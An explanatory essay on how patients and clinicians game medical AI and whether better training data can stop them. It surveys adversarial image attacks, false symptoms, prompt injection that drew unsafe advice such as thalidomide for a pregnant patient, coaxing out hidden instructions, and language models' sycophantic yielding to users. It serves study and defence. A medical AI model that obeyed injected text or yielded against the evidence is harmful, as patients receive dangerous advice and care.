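# Patients who learn to game medical AI, and whether training data can stop them

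## How a patient can game a diagnostic system

Medical AI systems read scans, answer health questions and sort patients by urgency. Some also decide, or help to decide, who gets a drug, a sick note or an earlier appointment. A patient who wants one of these has a reason to choose what information the system receives. *Gaming* means changing the inputs to a decision rule to get a better decision without changing the facts the decision should be based on. Developers, security researchers, economists and doctors disagree about whether more or better training data can stop it.

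An online service, invented here as an example, prescribes a weight-loss drug. Applicants fill in a questionnaire (height, weight, age, other illnesses, current medicines) and upload one photograph of their whole body and one of their face. A model approves people whose body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 30 or more, and most applications never reach a doctor.

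The model is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a set of categories, here "eligible" and "not eligible". Its developers trained it on examples rather than writing down what an eligible applicant looks like. They gathered, say, 50,000 earlier applications from clinics where a nurse had weighed everyone, and labelled each with the correct answer. Training gradually adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels as often as possible. To measure accuracy, the developers kept some labelled cases out of training and counted how many the finished model got right.

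That count depends on the cases as much as on the model. The *training distribution* is the population of cases that the training data came from, including how often each kind of case occurs, and the measured accuracy holds only for cases like those. Suppose the model is right about 96% of honest applications and 10% of applications with a false weight. In the clinics, with a nurse and a scale in the room, 1% of applicants misstated their weight, so the model scored 95%. If 30% misstate it once the service is online, the same model's accuracy falls to 70%.

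*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets in use. Most of it involves no deceit. Researchers look for it by comparing a model's scores on new cases from the same source as its training data (internal validation) with its scores on cases from elsewhere (external validation). The external scores are usually lower. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which scores fell by more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, on outside data in almost a quarter of deep-learning studies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly clears. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, such drops should be expected because hospitals differ in their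 patients, scanners and record systems.

Pathology models, which read microscope slides, pick up the signature of the scanner, the stain and the hospital along with the disease. Training data can greatly reduce this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven such models further on images of the same tissue under 50 combinations of scanner and stain, then tested them with scanners and stains left out of that training. Given one small patch of tissue, a model had to find the same patch among 256 candidates from another scanner. The seven models succeeded in 75% to 98% of trials before the extra training and in more than 99% after it. Testing on the same tissue used in training inflates this result, but a measure of robustness across hospitals also rose for all seven models.

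The method works because scanners do not change in response to a model's diagnoses. Applicants for a weight-loss drug do change their answers when a model refuses them, so deploying the model changes the data it will later meet. This is called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can happen without cheating, as when a navigation app recommends the fastest road and fills it with cars. But people can cheat as well. Borrowers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model break the correlations that the model learned, and if the bank retrains on the new data, its customers may adapt again. *Strategic classification* is the theory of this deliberate version, in which people can alter their features at a cost.

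### Three routes to a wrong output

Suppose an applicant with a body mass index of 24 wants the drug. She has three different ways to get approved, and a measure that stops one may not stop the others.

She could alter her photograph so subtly that any doctor would still see a person of normal weight, but the model's answer would flip. Researchers call this an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose to make a model err, often in a way no human would notice or be misled by. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays and steered it towards changes that made a disease classifier fail. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56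 for classifiers looking for a single condition, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for those looking for many diseases at once. The clinical reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-condition images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images, so in about a quarter of the latter the redrawing may have changed the visible disease as well as the model's answer. The attack also used the classifier's internal workings, which an applicant on a website can't access.

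It would be far simpler for her to type in a false weight. This is *false evidence*, an input that looks genuine but misstates the facts. The model correctly reads the number she typed, and a doctor who worked from the same form would also approve her.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how invented symptoms affect diagnosis. One language model played the patient in 85 cases, and five leading models from early 2026 played the doctor. In one script, a patient with harmless positional vertigo also reported slurred speech and blurred vision, which point towards a small stroke. Such fabrications lowered diagnostic accuracy by 19 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Withholding true facts lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average, and models that asked more questions recovered more of those facts. Questioning did not help against invented symptoms, because the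 models already heard almost as many true facts as before but reasoned badly from the mixture of true and false ones. The simulated patients lied to derail the diagnosis in general rather than to get a particular prescription, and no human doctors took the same test.

The last route becomes available if the service replaces its form with a chatbot built on a language model. The model then receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's words as the same kind of text, and can confuse them. *Prompt injection* is text that a language model treats as an instruction when it should treat it only as information. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish direct injection, which a user types, from indirect injection, which is in a document that the model reads, such as an imported clinical note. Plain persuasion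 may also work. Language models tend to agree with or yield to their users against the evidence, a tendency called *sycophancy*, so an applicant has a reason to argue with a refusal.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) shows that inserted text can make models give unsafe medical advice. Three small commercial models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 simulated consultations with inserted instructions, and in 4 of 108 matched consultations without them. In October 2025, the researchers tried their most dangerous scenario, recommending thalidomide to a pregnant patient, on three flagship models of the time and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Those models are now more than a year old. The study also assumed that the attacker was a third party who altered messages on their way to the model, with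 the patient as the victim. But the inserted text was part of the patient's own message, which a patient trying to game the system controls completely.

The routes overlap in practice. Some of the insertions Lee and colleagues used were fake research summaries, so they were both injections and false evidence.

### Who does it, and what they want

Security researchers start from a *threat model*, a statement of who may attack a system and what those attackers want, know and can change. One threat model will not cover everyone who uses a diagnostic system.

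Some patients feign or exaggerate illness for an outside reward such as drugs, money or leave, which doctors call *malingering*. Others hide symptoms. A driver who has had a blackout may keep quiet about it to save a licence, and a psychiatric patient may play down suicidal thoughts to stay out of hospital. Concealment does harm when the interviewer doesn't ask about what the patient is hiding. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) tested an interviewing model on 256 simulated presentations designed to draw out unsafe behaviour. Training cut the share in which the model underrated an acute risk from 30.5% to 12.9%. Some of the remaining failures were omissions, such as not probing for a crisis that the patient had concealed. A filter that screens the model's replies for harmful text would miss these omissions, because the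 replies contain no harmful text to detect.

Both motives appear in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, an interview study of twelve young people in Britain whose mental health had been assessed by questionnaires and human assessors. One man put 10 for every item because he feared that a lower score would not qualify him for support. One woman said she was "lying through my teeth" because the truth would get her admitted. The man may well have needed the help he was after, and it isn't clear that a system that caught him would have helped anyone. Even if he was as ill as his form suggested, he counts as an *adversarial user*, which means someone who chooses what to show or tell a system in order to get a particular output, whether or not it is the correct one.

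Clinicians game systems too, sometimes on a patient's behalf. For example, a doctor might record a body mass index of 29.6 as 30 so that an insurer will pay for treatment. *Upcoding* is recording a more serious or costlier diagnosis or service than the facts support in order to raise payment. Clinicians are well placed to game a system because they often see both the data that go into it and its preliminary output.

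*SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues, asked 106 American healthcare workers how feasible different attacks were for different people. The workers rated patients as the least capable attackers. For altering the data that a system receives, the average rating was 2.40 for patients, 4.58 for healthcare practitioners and 5.18 for cybercriminals. But these respondents knew AI mostly from electronic records and office work, where staff enter the data. In the weight-loss service the applicant enters all of it, so the ranking would probably be different.

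Some honest patients describe themselves badly. In *Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, Swedish users of an automated symptom checker found its questions hard to answer accurately and worried about where a wrong answer would lead. One wondered how much to write "to be taken seriously". *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) collects 692 medical dialogues in which patients contradict themselves, state false facts, diagnose themselves or refuse care, and describes these behaviours as "not adversarial by intent". Language models had particular trouble with contradictions, often accepting one of two incompatible statements without asking for clarification. Vagueness and incoherence alone seem to do less harm, and caused no significant loss of accuracy in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The greater danger for such patients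 may be that a defence against gaming misclassifies their confusion as deceit.

### How users learn the rule

An applicant can work out an unpublished decision rule by changing one answer after each refusal and applying again, since every refusal narrows down which answers the model accepts. If the decision depended on a single number, seven yes-or-no decisions would in principle be enough to find the threshold among 128 possible values. A single refusal that gives its reason can reveal as much. The applicant only needs to be able to get decisions from the model, without technical skill or access to its internals. The healthcare workers whom Chang and colleagues surveyed rated patients' ability to do this at 4.93, about the same as that of the companies that host the models. Repeated attempts do not prove bad intent. Several of the Swedish patients logged out of the symptom checker and started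 again because they had got lost in it, and in a server log they would look much like someone searching for a threshold.

A chatbot can also reveal its rule in conversation. Developers usually put the service's policy in hidden instructions, which users can sometimes coax the model into revealing. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers raised their average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2% by working over several turns. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so these figures are out of date.

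Most people will learn about the system by asking someone who got the drug, rather than by probing it themselves. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical paper, models users who cannot see a classifier but estimate its rule from their friends' details and the decisions those friends received. Its real-world example is SCHUFA, the German credit score, whose secret formula campaigners tried to reconstruct from volunteers' data. An earlier paper quoted there concluded that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its outcomes. Secrecy does affect who learns the rule, and in experiments on loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding it disproportionately harmed users with few social connections. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj,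 2020) also models groups that pick up information at different speeds. A service may therefore see fairly naive applicants in its pilot and well-briefed ones a year later, and the well-briefed applicants may not be those who most need the drug.

### Four views of the problem

What a developer should do depends on what kind of problem this is, and people disagree about that. Those who trust training data think a model fails on manipulated cases because it was trained on too few of them, so collecting more with correct labels and retraining will fix it. Those from computer security expect opponents to look for whatever the last round of training missed, as happened with adversarial examples, and judge a system by how well it withstands attackers who adapt. Those who think in terms of incentives and evidence expect people to respond to any rule that rewards them. Where a false application looks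 exactly like a true one, they would change what people gain by lying or what proof they must provide. Those who start from clinical practice point out that patients have always deceived doctors, and think that examination, records, follow-up and a tolerance for some error can contain the problem for AI as they have for doctors.

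## The view that better training data can solve it

In the clinics where the weight-loss service gathered its training data, 1% of applicants misstated their weight, so about 500 of the 50,000 applications were false. People who trust training data aren't surprised that the model got nine in ten false applications wrong, because with 99 honest examples for every dishonest one, a model scores very well by accepting every stated weight. They see gaming as a gap in the data, like missing scans from one type of scanner, and propose fixing it the same way: developers would collect or produce manipulated cases, label them correctly and train the model again.

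A model may be able to learn a lot from false applications. The body in a photograph may not match the weight the patient typed. False answers may cluster just above a body mass index of 30, and someone refused on Monday may reapply on Tuesday claiming to weigh ten kilograms more. A model can learn these signs only if its training data contain enough false applications labelled as false.

Adding more ordinary data helps slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how often altered images fooled 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, from about 36% at the smallest size to 23% at the largest on their fitted curve. Some of that drop may be due to model size, because the bigger datasets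 tended to go with bigger models. The most robust classifier, which was fooled 10% of the time, was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and classifiers trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. The content of the data seems to matter more than the amount, which is a reason to add manipulated cases on purpose.

### Training on attacked examples

In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it the correct label for each attacked input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

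min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort photographs of moles, and patients with a "suspicious" mole get an appointment within two weeks. The symbols then mean the following:

- x is one photograph, stored as a long list of colour values between 0 and 255.
- y is its correct label, "suspicious" or "harmless", from a dermatologist's examination.
- δ is a change to the photograph, that is, an amount to add to or subtract from each colour value.
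- Δ is the set of changes that the developers allow the attacker, for instance all those that move no colour value by more than 8.
- θ stands for the model's internal numbers, which training adjusts.
- L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.
- E is the average over the training distribution.

The formula works from the inside out, starting with the "max". Given a photograph of a harmless mole, an attack program calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves every value slightly in that direction and pulls back any that has passed the limit of 8. After about ten such steps, the photograph should look much the same to a dermatologist, but it is close to the worst that the model could meet within the limit. For the "min", training adjusts θ so that the model labels this attacked photograph "harmless".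 The program then attacks the adjusted model with the next photographs, and the cycle runs through the whole dataset many times. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

After training models on attacked samples, Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". Developers still use the method. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), for example, used a mixture of clean and attacked samples to train a medical model that handles images and text.

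If the loss stays small for every change in Δ, then no change in Δ can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside Δ, such as a different lamp or a colour filter, which may shift many values by far more than 8. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a classifier on images overlaid with geometric patterns, the training also protected it against patterns with new shapes, but not against patterns with new colours.

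A photograph of somebody else's melanoma is a harder case, because nobody has altered it. "Suspicious" is the correct label for the picture, even though it is wrong for the patient who sent it. If developers labeled such pictures "harmless" in the training data, they would teach the model to dismiss real melanomas. They would have to give the model something else to compare the picture with, such as earlier photographs of the patient's skin.

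Developers can widen Δ, but a model that must withstand more attacks tends to do worse on honest inputs. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, to train the same kind of classifier with and without attacks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.1% after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training. They argue that much of this loss is unnecessary, because ordinary adversarial training prepares for an opponent who gains from any mistake, while real opponents want particular ones. A patient who hopes for a quick appointment gains only if the model calls a harmless mole suspicious, so developers could train against that error alone. In the paper's experiments, training against the opponent's actual aims generally kept more of the ordinary accuracy and resisted such opponents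 better. However, developers may guess those aims wrongly, and a medical service may have some users who exaggerate their symptoms and others who conceal them.

### How many more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how much more data this kind of protection needs in a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each case is a list of d numbers. Cases in one class scatter around a centre with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and cases in the other class scatter around that centre's mirror image. Schmidt and colleagues set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to classify new cases with at most 1% error. Then they let an attacker shift each of the d numbers by up to a small amount ε. Keeping the error at 1% under this attack takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than roughly ε²√d/log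 d examples, no learning method does much better than guessing. So if ε stays fixed, a picture with a hundred times as many pixels needs about ten times as many examples.

The reason is that a classifier built from one example weights each of the d numbers inaccurately. On honest cases these errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can push every number in whichever direction does harm, so that the errors add up. Only more examples will make the errors smaller.

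Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same shortage in real images. Their adversarially trained model correctly classified 47% of attacked CIFAR10 test pictures, about 50 percentage points less than on its training pictures. But the need for extra data depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, where every number was either +1 or −1, a simple rounding step removed that need.

Later work bore out part of the optimism. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the additional examples in the same Gaussian problem need no labels, and gained over 5 points on CIFAR10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% with 300 million synthetic images. They also predicted that progress would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance by scaling alone would take 25,000 of the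 best chips of the time about 3,000 years. People also seem to stop at around 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. More data did improve robustness, but few clinics could afford to use it on this scale. A clinic is unlikely to have 300 million photographs of moles, so it would have to generate most of them, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that poorer synthetic images helped less.

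### The precedent of spam and card fraud

Advocates of retraining can argue that it is worthwhile even if some patients still fool the model. They can point to email, which people still use after more than twenty years of spammers and filters adapting to each other.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was among the first papers to treat this as a game. Its spam filter added up how strongly each word in a message pointed to spam, and it missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A version that took account of what such a spammer would do missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 genuine messages. This result assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods. When both sides kept adapting, words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so the spammers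 dropped them, and then the words looked innocent again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels, but in every round it did better than a filter that ignored the spammer.

Spam filters in use today work well, according to the companies that make them. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Filters need continual updating, though. In 2024 Google added a language model trained on spam, which blocked 20% more spam than before, according to its *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

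Card fraud looks similar. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, counts 1.8 million cases of fraud on UK cards in 2016 and 3.8 million in 2025. Yet annual losses fell from £618 million to £595 million, and by about a third as a share of card spending. Banks stopped a further £1.33 billion in 2025. Retraining explains only part of this. Chips made cards harder to copy, and losses from counterfeit cards fell from £37 million to £5 million over the same years. One-time passcodes reduced the average loss per case, although criminals now trick customers into handing the codes over.

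### Whether medicine offers the same conditions

Retraining works in these industries because labels arrive fast, attempts are plentiful and most errors are cheap.

Cardholders complain when they notice a strange payment. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found that about 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that card issuers also set a deadline for disputing a payment, which limits how long a merchant must wait to learn whether it was fraudulent. Models trained on recent labelled fraud are especially good at catching further fraud from an attack already under way.

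Banks do worse when they learn outcomes late. Losses from investment scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025, and victims can take years to realise they were scammed. Delay isn't the only cause, since people who trust a fraudster also ignore their bank's warnings. In consumer credit, outcomes take 12 to 36 months to emerge, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A lender can meanwhile monitor applications for changes, but this raises false alarms because harmless variation looks much like a real shift.

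Some medical labels are available quickly, while others can't be obtained at all. A patient who exaggerates to get an earlier appointment will see a doctor within weeks, and the doctor can record what was wrong. A dermatologist will examine the moles that the model flags as suspicious, but perhaps nobody will examine the ones it clears. If someone gets a sick note for back pain, an examination may never establish how much it hurt. The weight-loss service could get its labels from a bathroom scale, but nobody from the service is there to read it.

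Medicine also lacks the complaints that expose card fraud. Cardholders report fraud because they want their money back, but a patient who got a drug by typing a false weight may be the only one who knows, and has no reason to report it. If the service takes the lack of complaints as proof that its approvals were right, every successful lie is labeled "eligible" in the next training set, and retraining would make the model easier to game.

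The service could pay for labels instead. Suppose it has 50,000 applicants a year and sends a random 2% to a pharmacy to be weighed. If 30% of applicants misstate their weight, the 1,000 checks should turn up 300 false applications. But some of the people selected would drop out rather than go, probably including many who had lied.

Three hundred examples a year is very few compared with email. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, and a spammer sends the same text to so many people that the first few reports can protect the rest. Fraudsters also retry old tricks to see whether the filters still catch them, which gives the defenders more examples. A patient may apply only two or three times, in her own words. If advice on what to write spread online, many applications would look alike, which would provide more examples of the same trick.

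*"In vivo" spam filtering*, an essay by Fawcett from the early 2000s, describes a missed spam message as a slight irritation and a blocked genuine one as potentially critical, so a filter can let doubtful messages through. Missing a card fraud also usually does the customer little harm, since the average one in Britain costs £158 and the bank almost always refunds it. A prescribing service can do harm by being either too lenient or too strict. It may give a weight-loss drug to someone with an eating disorder, or refuse someone who is ill. Mistakes in other medical decisions do less harm. Moving an appointment forward by a week takes a slot from somebody else, and a two-day sick note deprives an employer of two days' work. Retraining looks most promising for appointments, where a mistake usually does little harm and the doctor soon finds out the truth, and least promising for prescribing to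 people whom nobody examines.

### Manufacturing difficult cases

Developers who can't wait for labels from real users can manipulate cases where they already know the truth. One way to do this is *red-teaming*, deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Much of this work on medical models still relies on small sets of prompts or covers only one kind of failure, according to *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), so automating it is attractive.

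Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built an automated framework called DAS ("Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic") and tested 15 language models with it. For the main robustness test, they used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and kept 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program then altered these with six tools. It could replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct", reverse the question, add wrong options, insert irrelevant but plausible sentences, plant a misleading cue or make a vital sign physiologically impossible. After each answer, the program chose or combined tools again, for up to five rounds.

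The models eventually gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions they had first got right. The rate was 87% for commercial models and 98% for open ones, and the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, still failed on 69%. Pan and colleagues then attacked the six best performers on HealthBench, a collection of open-ended cases written by physicians, with the three tools that suit free text. Failure rates there exceeded 70%.

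These figures are weak evidence of how often a patient would succeed. The models are well over a year old, the program had several tries at each question, and patients don't reverse exam questions. The framework is more useful as a source of training data, because every altered case comes from one with a known answer and can be labeled without a new examination. But Pan and colleagues used it only to test models and did not retrain any on the failures. The six tools are also just one Δ, and a model trained on their output would not be guaranteed to withstand a seventh.

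A different project, also named *SafeMed-R1* (2026), did build its attacks to make a model more robust. Its dataset contains about 10,000 Chinese medical queries, including requests for diagnoses or prescriptions that the model is not authorized to give. Over two months, 160 physicians reviewed the material, and a panel re-examined the 6.4% of items that the model had failed five times. Even manufactured cases need a lot of doctors' time to be labeled reliably.

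Training data can also come from simulated patients. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a model on consultations in which a second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, plays the patient from a full medical record. Some of these patients describe their medicines in everyday words, and all of them withhold details of their history until the doctor asks directly. Because developers know the true details from the record, they can produce as many labelled conversations as they can afford.

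Most simulated patients are reticent rather than dishonest. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems with them. *Doctor-R1* (2025) discards conversations in which the simulated patient departs from its script, for instance by making up symptoms. This makes sense for teaching ordinary history-taking, since an accidental invention would make the label unreliable, but it also removes the behaviour a model would need to see to resist gaming. Developers would have to script the lies themselves, for example with a patient who wants a sick note and changes the story after a refusal.

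### What would count against this view

The weight-loss service could test this view on its own applicants. It would weigh a random sample, follow up with those who failed to appear, retrain the model on the results and start using it. Some months later, once applicants had had time to learn what the new model accepts, it would weigh another sample. There would be a strong case for better data if the new model got 60% of the false applications right, up from 10%, stayed near that level through several rounds and did no worse with honest applicants.

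Supporters of this view would be wrong about this service if the gain from labelled lies disappeared each time before new labels arrived, or if the model caught liars only by also refusing many honest people. They would also be wrong if thousands of labelled lies brought no gain at all, since the false applications would then probably be too similar to the true ones for the model to separate. Researchers could test the view in a laboratory by training a model on a wide range of manipulations and then giving new attackers time to study it. If the attackers succeeded as often as before, with no more effort, the training would have taught the model only about known attacks.

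## The view that it is a security problem, and the analogy with adversarial examples

Computer security researchers would expect the new attackers to succeed. A dataset of past attacks records what people did to an earlier model, and people who can study the current model will do something else. Collecting more data doesn't change this, because developers must choose the dataset before they release the model, and attackers can study the model after its release.

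### The attacker's advantage

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Suppose a website sells a fixed script of answers for getting the weight-loss drug. The service can train its model on some of the resulting applications, and the model will learn to recognise the rest. But suppose the seller tests the script on every new version of the model and rewrites it until it works. The applications the service has collected then show only what fooled the previous version. The service has no stable population of attacks to train on, because the seller adapts the script to each new version.

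In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) compare the problem of adversarial examples to ordinary hacking, in which a defender must guard against every conceivable attack, including future ones, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose training has made the service's model 99% likely to resist any given trick. If applicants try 100 different tricks, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Whoever finds it can post it online for the next thousand applicants to use. The 99% figure would therefore be a very poor guide to how many false applications the model approves a month later.

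The early history of adversarial examples fits this account. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, a handful of follow-up papers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues had done better, and on a standard set of handwritten digits nobody had broken it with the small changes it was designed to resist. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and made large changes to the background. Every digit was still legible, but the model got none of them right. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the picture, needed no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six tries.

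The attacker's advantage depends on having many tries and seeing the results. A patient who can apply only twice a year gets few tries, unless she learns from others. A model that has learned to catch one kind of lie may also catch similar ones. And a defence can be worth having even if some attacks get through, as spam filters show. But the security argument does show that a model's accuracy on a fixed set of cases isn't enough to promise that it will stay accurate against people who want to fool it.

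### Attacks on medical image classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) brought the subject into medicine with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers modelled on the best-known systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They then altered the test images to make each classifier give the wrong answer.

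Some of the alterations were too slight for a person to notice, while others were visible patches stuck onto the image. The researchers also varied what the attacker knew. An attacker with access to the classifier could use its internal numbers to calculate the alteration. An attacker without access trained a separate model of the same design, calculated the alteration on that, and hoped it would also fool the original classifier.

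| Accuracy on | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, with access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, without access | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, without access | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The bottom row is a control, in which the researchers made patches from real images of the class they wanted the classifier to choose, using the images it assigned to that class most confidently. These patches did far less damage than calculated ones, so merely covering part of the picture or adding a piece of diseased tissue doesn't explain the collapse. An attacker "without access" still knows the classifier's design and can train a copy.

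Developers have since moved on to vision-language models, which take an image together with a written question, but these have the same weakness. In December 2025, the first of the two projects called *SafeMed-R1* reported that medical models of this kind fell to about 25% accuracy under attack after ordinary training, while adversarially trained ones held up. In 2026, Chang and colleagues attacked another such model, with full access to it, and reduced its accuracy from 96.3% to 41.7% on MRI scans, from 72.7% to 32.7% on CT scans and from 70.0% to 16.7% on X-rays. Their example of an error is a model calling an X-ray an MRI scan.

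It has become harder to judge how well attacks work without access to a model's internals. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) calculated changes on stand-in models and tried them on six others, including two commercial systems whose internals they could not see. An AI model graded how far each answer had moved toward a wrong but plausible diagnosis. These grades, which are not success rates, averaged between 0.68 and 0.79 for three small open models, but only about 0.46 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Size does not explain all of the difference, because a fourth small model, built for medicine, scored 0.39.

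### From the laboratory to the billing office

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues asked who would use such attacks and gave four examples. In the first, from their own experiments, a classifier was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign, but after an invisible change to the photograph, it was 100% confident that the same mole was malignant. In the second, rotating the photograph changed the diagnosis from benign to malignant. That would be harder to call fraud, since a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle.

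In the next illustration, a doctor's note describes a patient with back pain and an alcohol problem, and an algorithm rates the patient's risk of opioid abuse as high. Someone replaces two medical terms with synonyms, and the rating drops to low. The algorithm was hypothetical, but in experiments such substitutions had changed the output of other text classifiers. The remaining example was real. The Endocrine Society, an American association of hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website to leave out the billing code for metabolic syndrome when treating obese patients, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

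Neither the reworded note nor the shortened claim contains a false statement. Finlayson and colleagues placed the billing advice in a "moral gray zone" because it helps patients get coverage as well as helping doctors get paid. They also imagined a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and types whatever combination of words and codes will get the insurer's algorithm to approve it. A model that checked only whether each entry was true would not catch any of these cases.

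Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. They wrote that cruder manipulation was extremely common, and they put medical fraud at $250 billion. They expected attackers to adopt sophisticated methods only after insurers had blocked the simple ones. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm melanoma before it paid to remove a mole, fraudsters would first submit pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked whose mole it was, they would start making invisible changes to the image.

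The 2018 paper explains why that check would catch a substitute but miss an altered image. Retinas, X-rays and skin are often as individual as fingerprints, so software can compare a new picture with the patient's earlier ones, but an invisible change leaves those personal marks in place. The paper also notes that most published classifiers shared a few basic designs, which makes an attack on one more likely to work on another, and that medicine might be slow to respond because hospitals take a long time to update their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still classified diseases with a 1978 edition of the coding system.

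In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues considered three possible attackers, none of them patients. They modelled one on a Florida dermatologist who had been sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. The others were a drug company that wants its trial to succeed and an insurer that wants to pay for fewer eye operations. All three handle images in bulk, can hire experts and stand to gain a great deal from each small improvement in their odds, unlike a patient who wants one sick note.

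By 2026, Chang and colleagues were listing patients among the possible attackers, with motives that include sick leave and hiding a stigmatised illness. About 39% of the 109 papers they reviewed dealt with adversarial examples, and only about 2% with models that predict a patient's risk of disease. But they found that security research on healthcare AI still took place mostly in controlled experiments. The amount of research on an attack is therefore a poor guide to how often people use it.

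### Where the analogy holds

The main reason to compare a patient's lie with an altered photograph is that someone chose each for its effect on the model. The pattern that made the classifier label a benign mole malignant was very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers could have tested the classifier on a million honest photographs without encountering it. Similarly, a patient gives a false weight in an application because it gets the application approved. Accuracy on honest cases measures how often the model errs when nobody is looking for its errors.

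Gilmer and colleagues cite an extreme case from an artificial problem, in which a model made fewer than one error in 100 million random cases but an attacker could still reliably find errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that security depends less on the number of errors than on whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. A phrase that gets a sick note out of a chatbot might never occur in a year of ordinary consultations. But once somebody posts it, thousands of people can use it, perhaps on several companies' chatbots if these run on the same underlying model.

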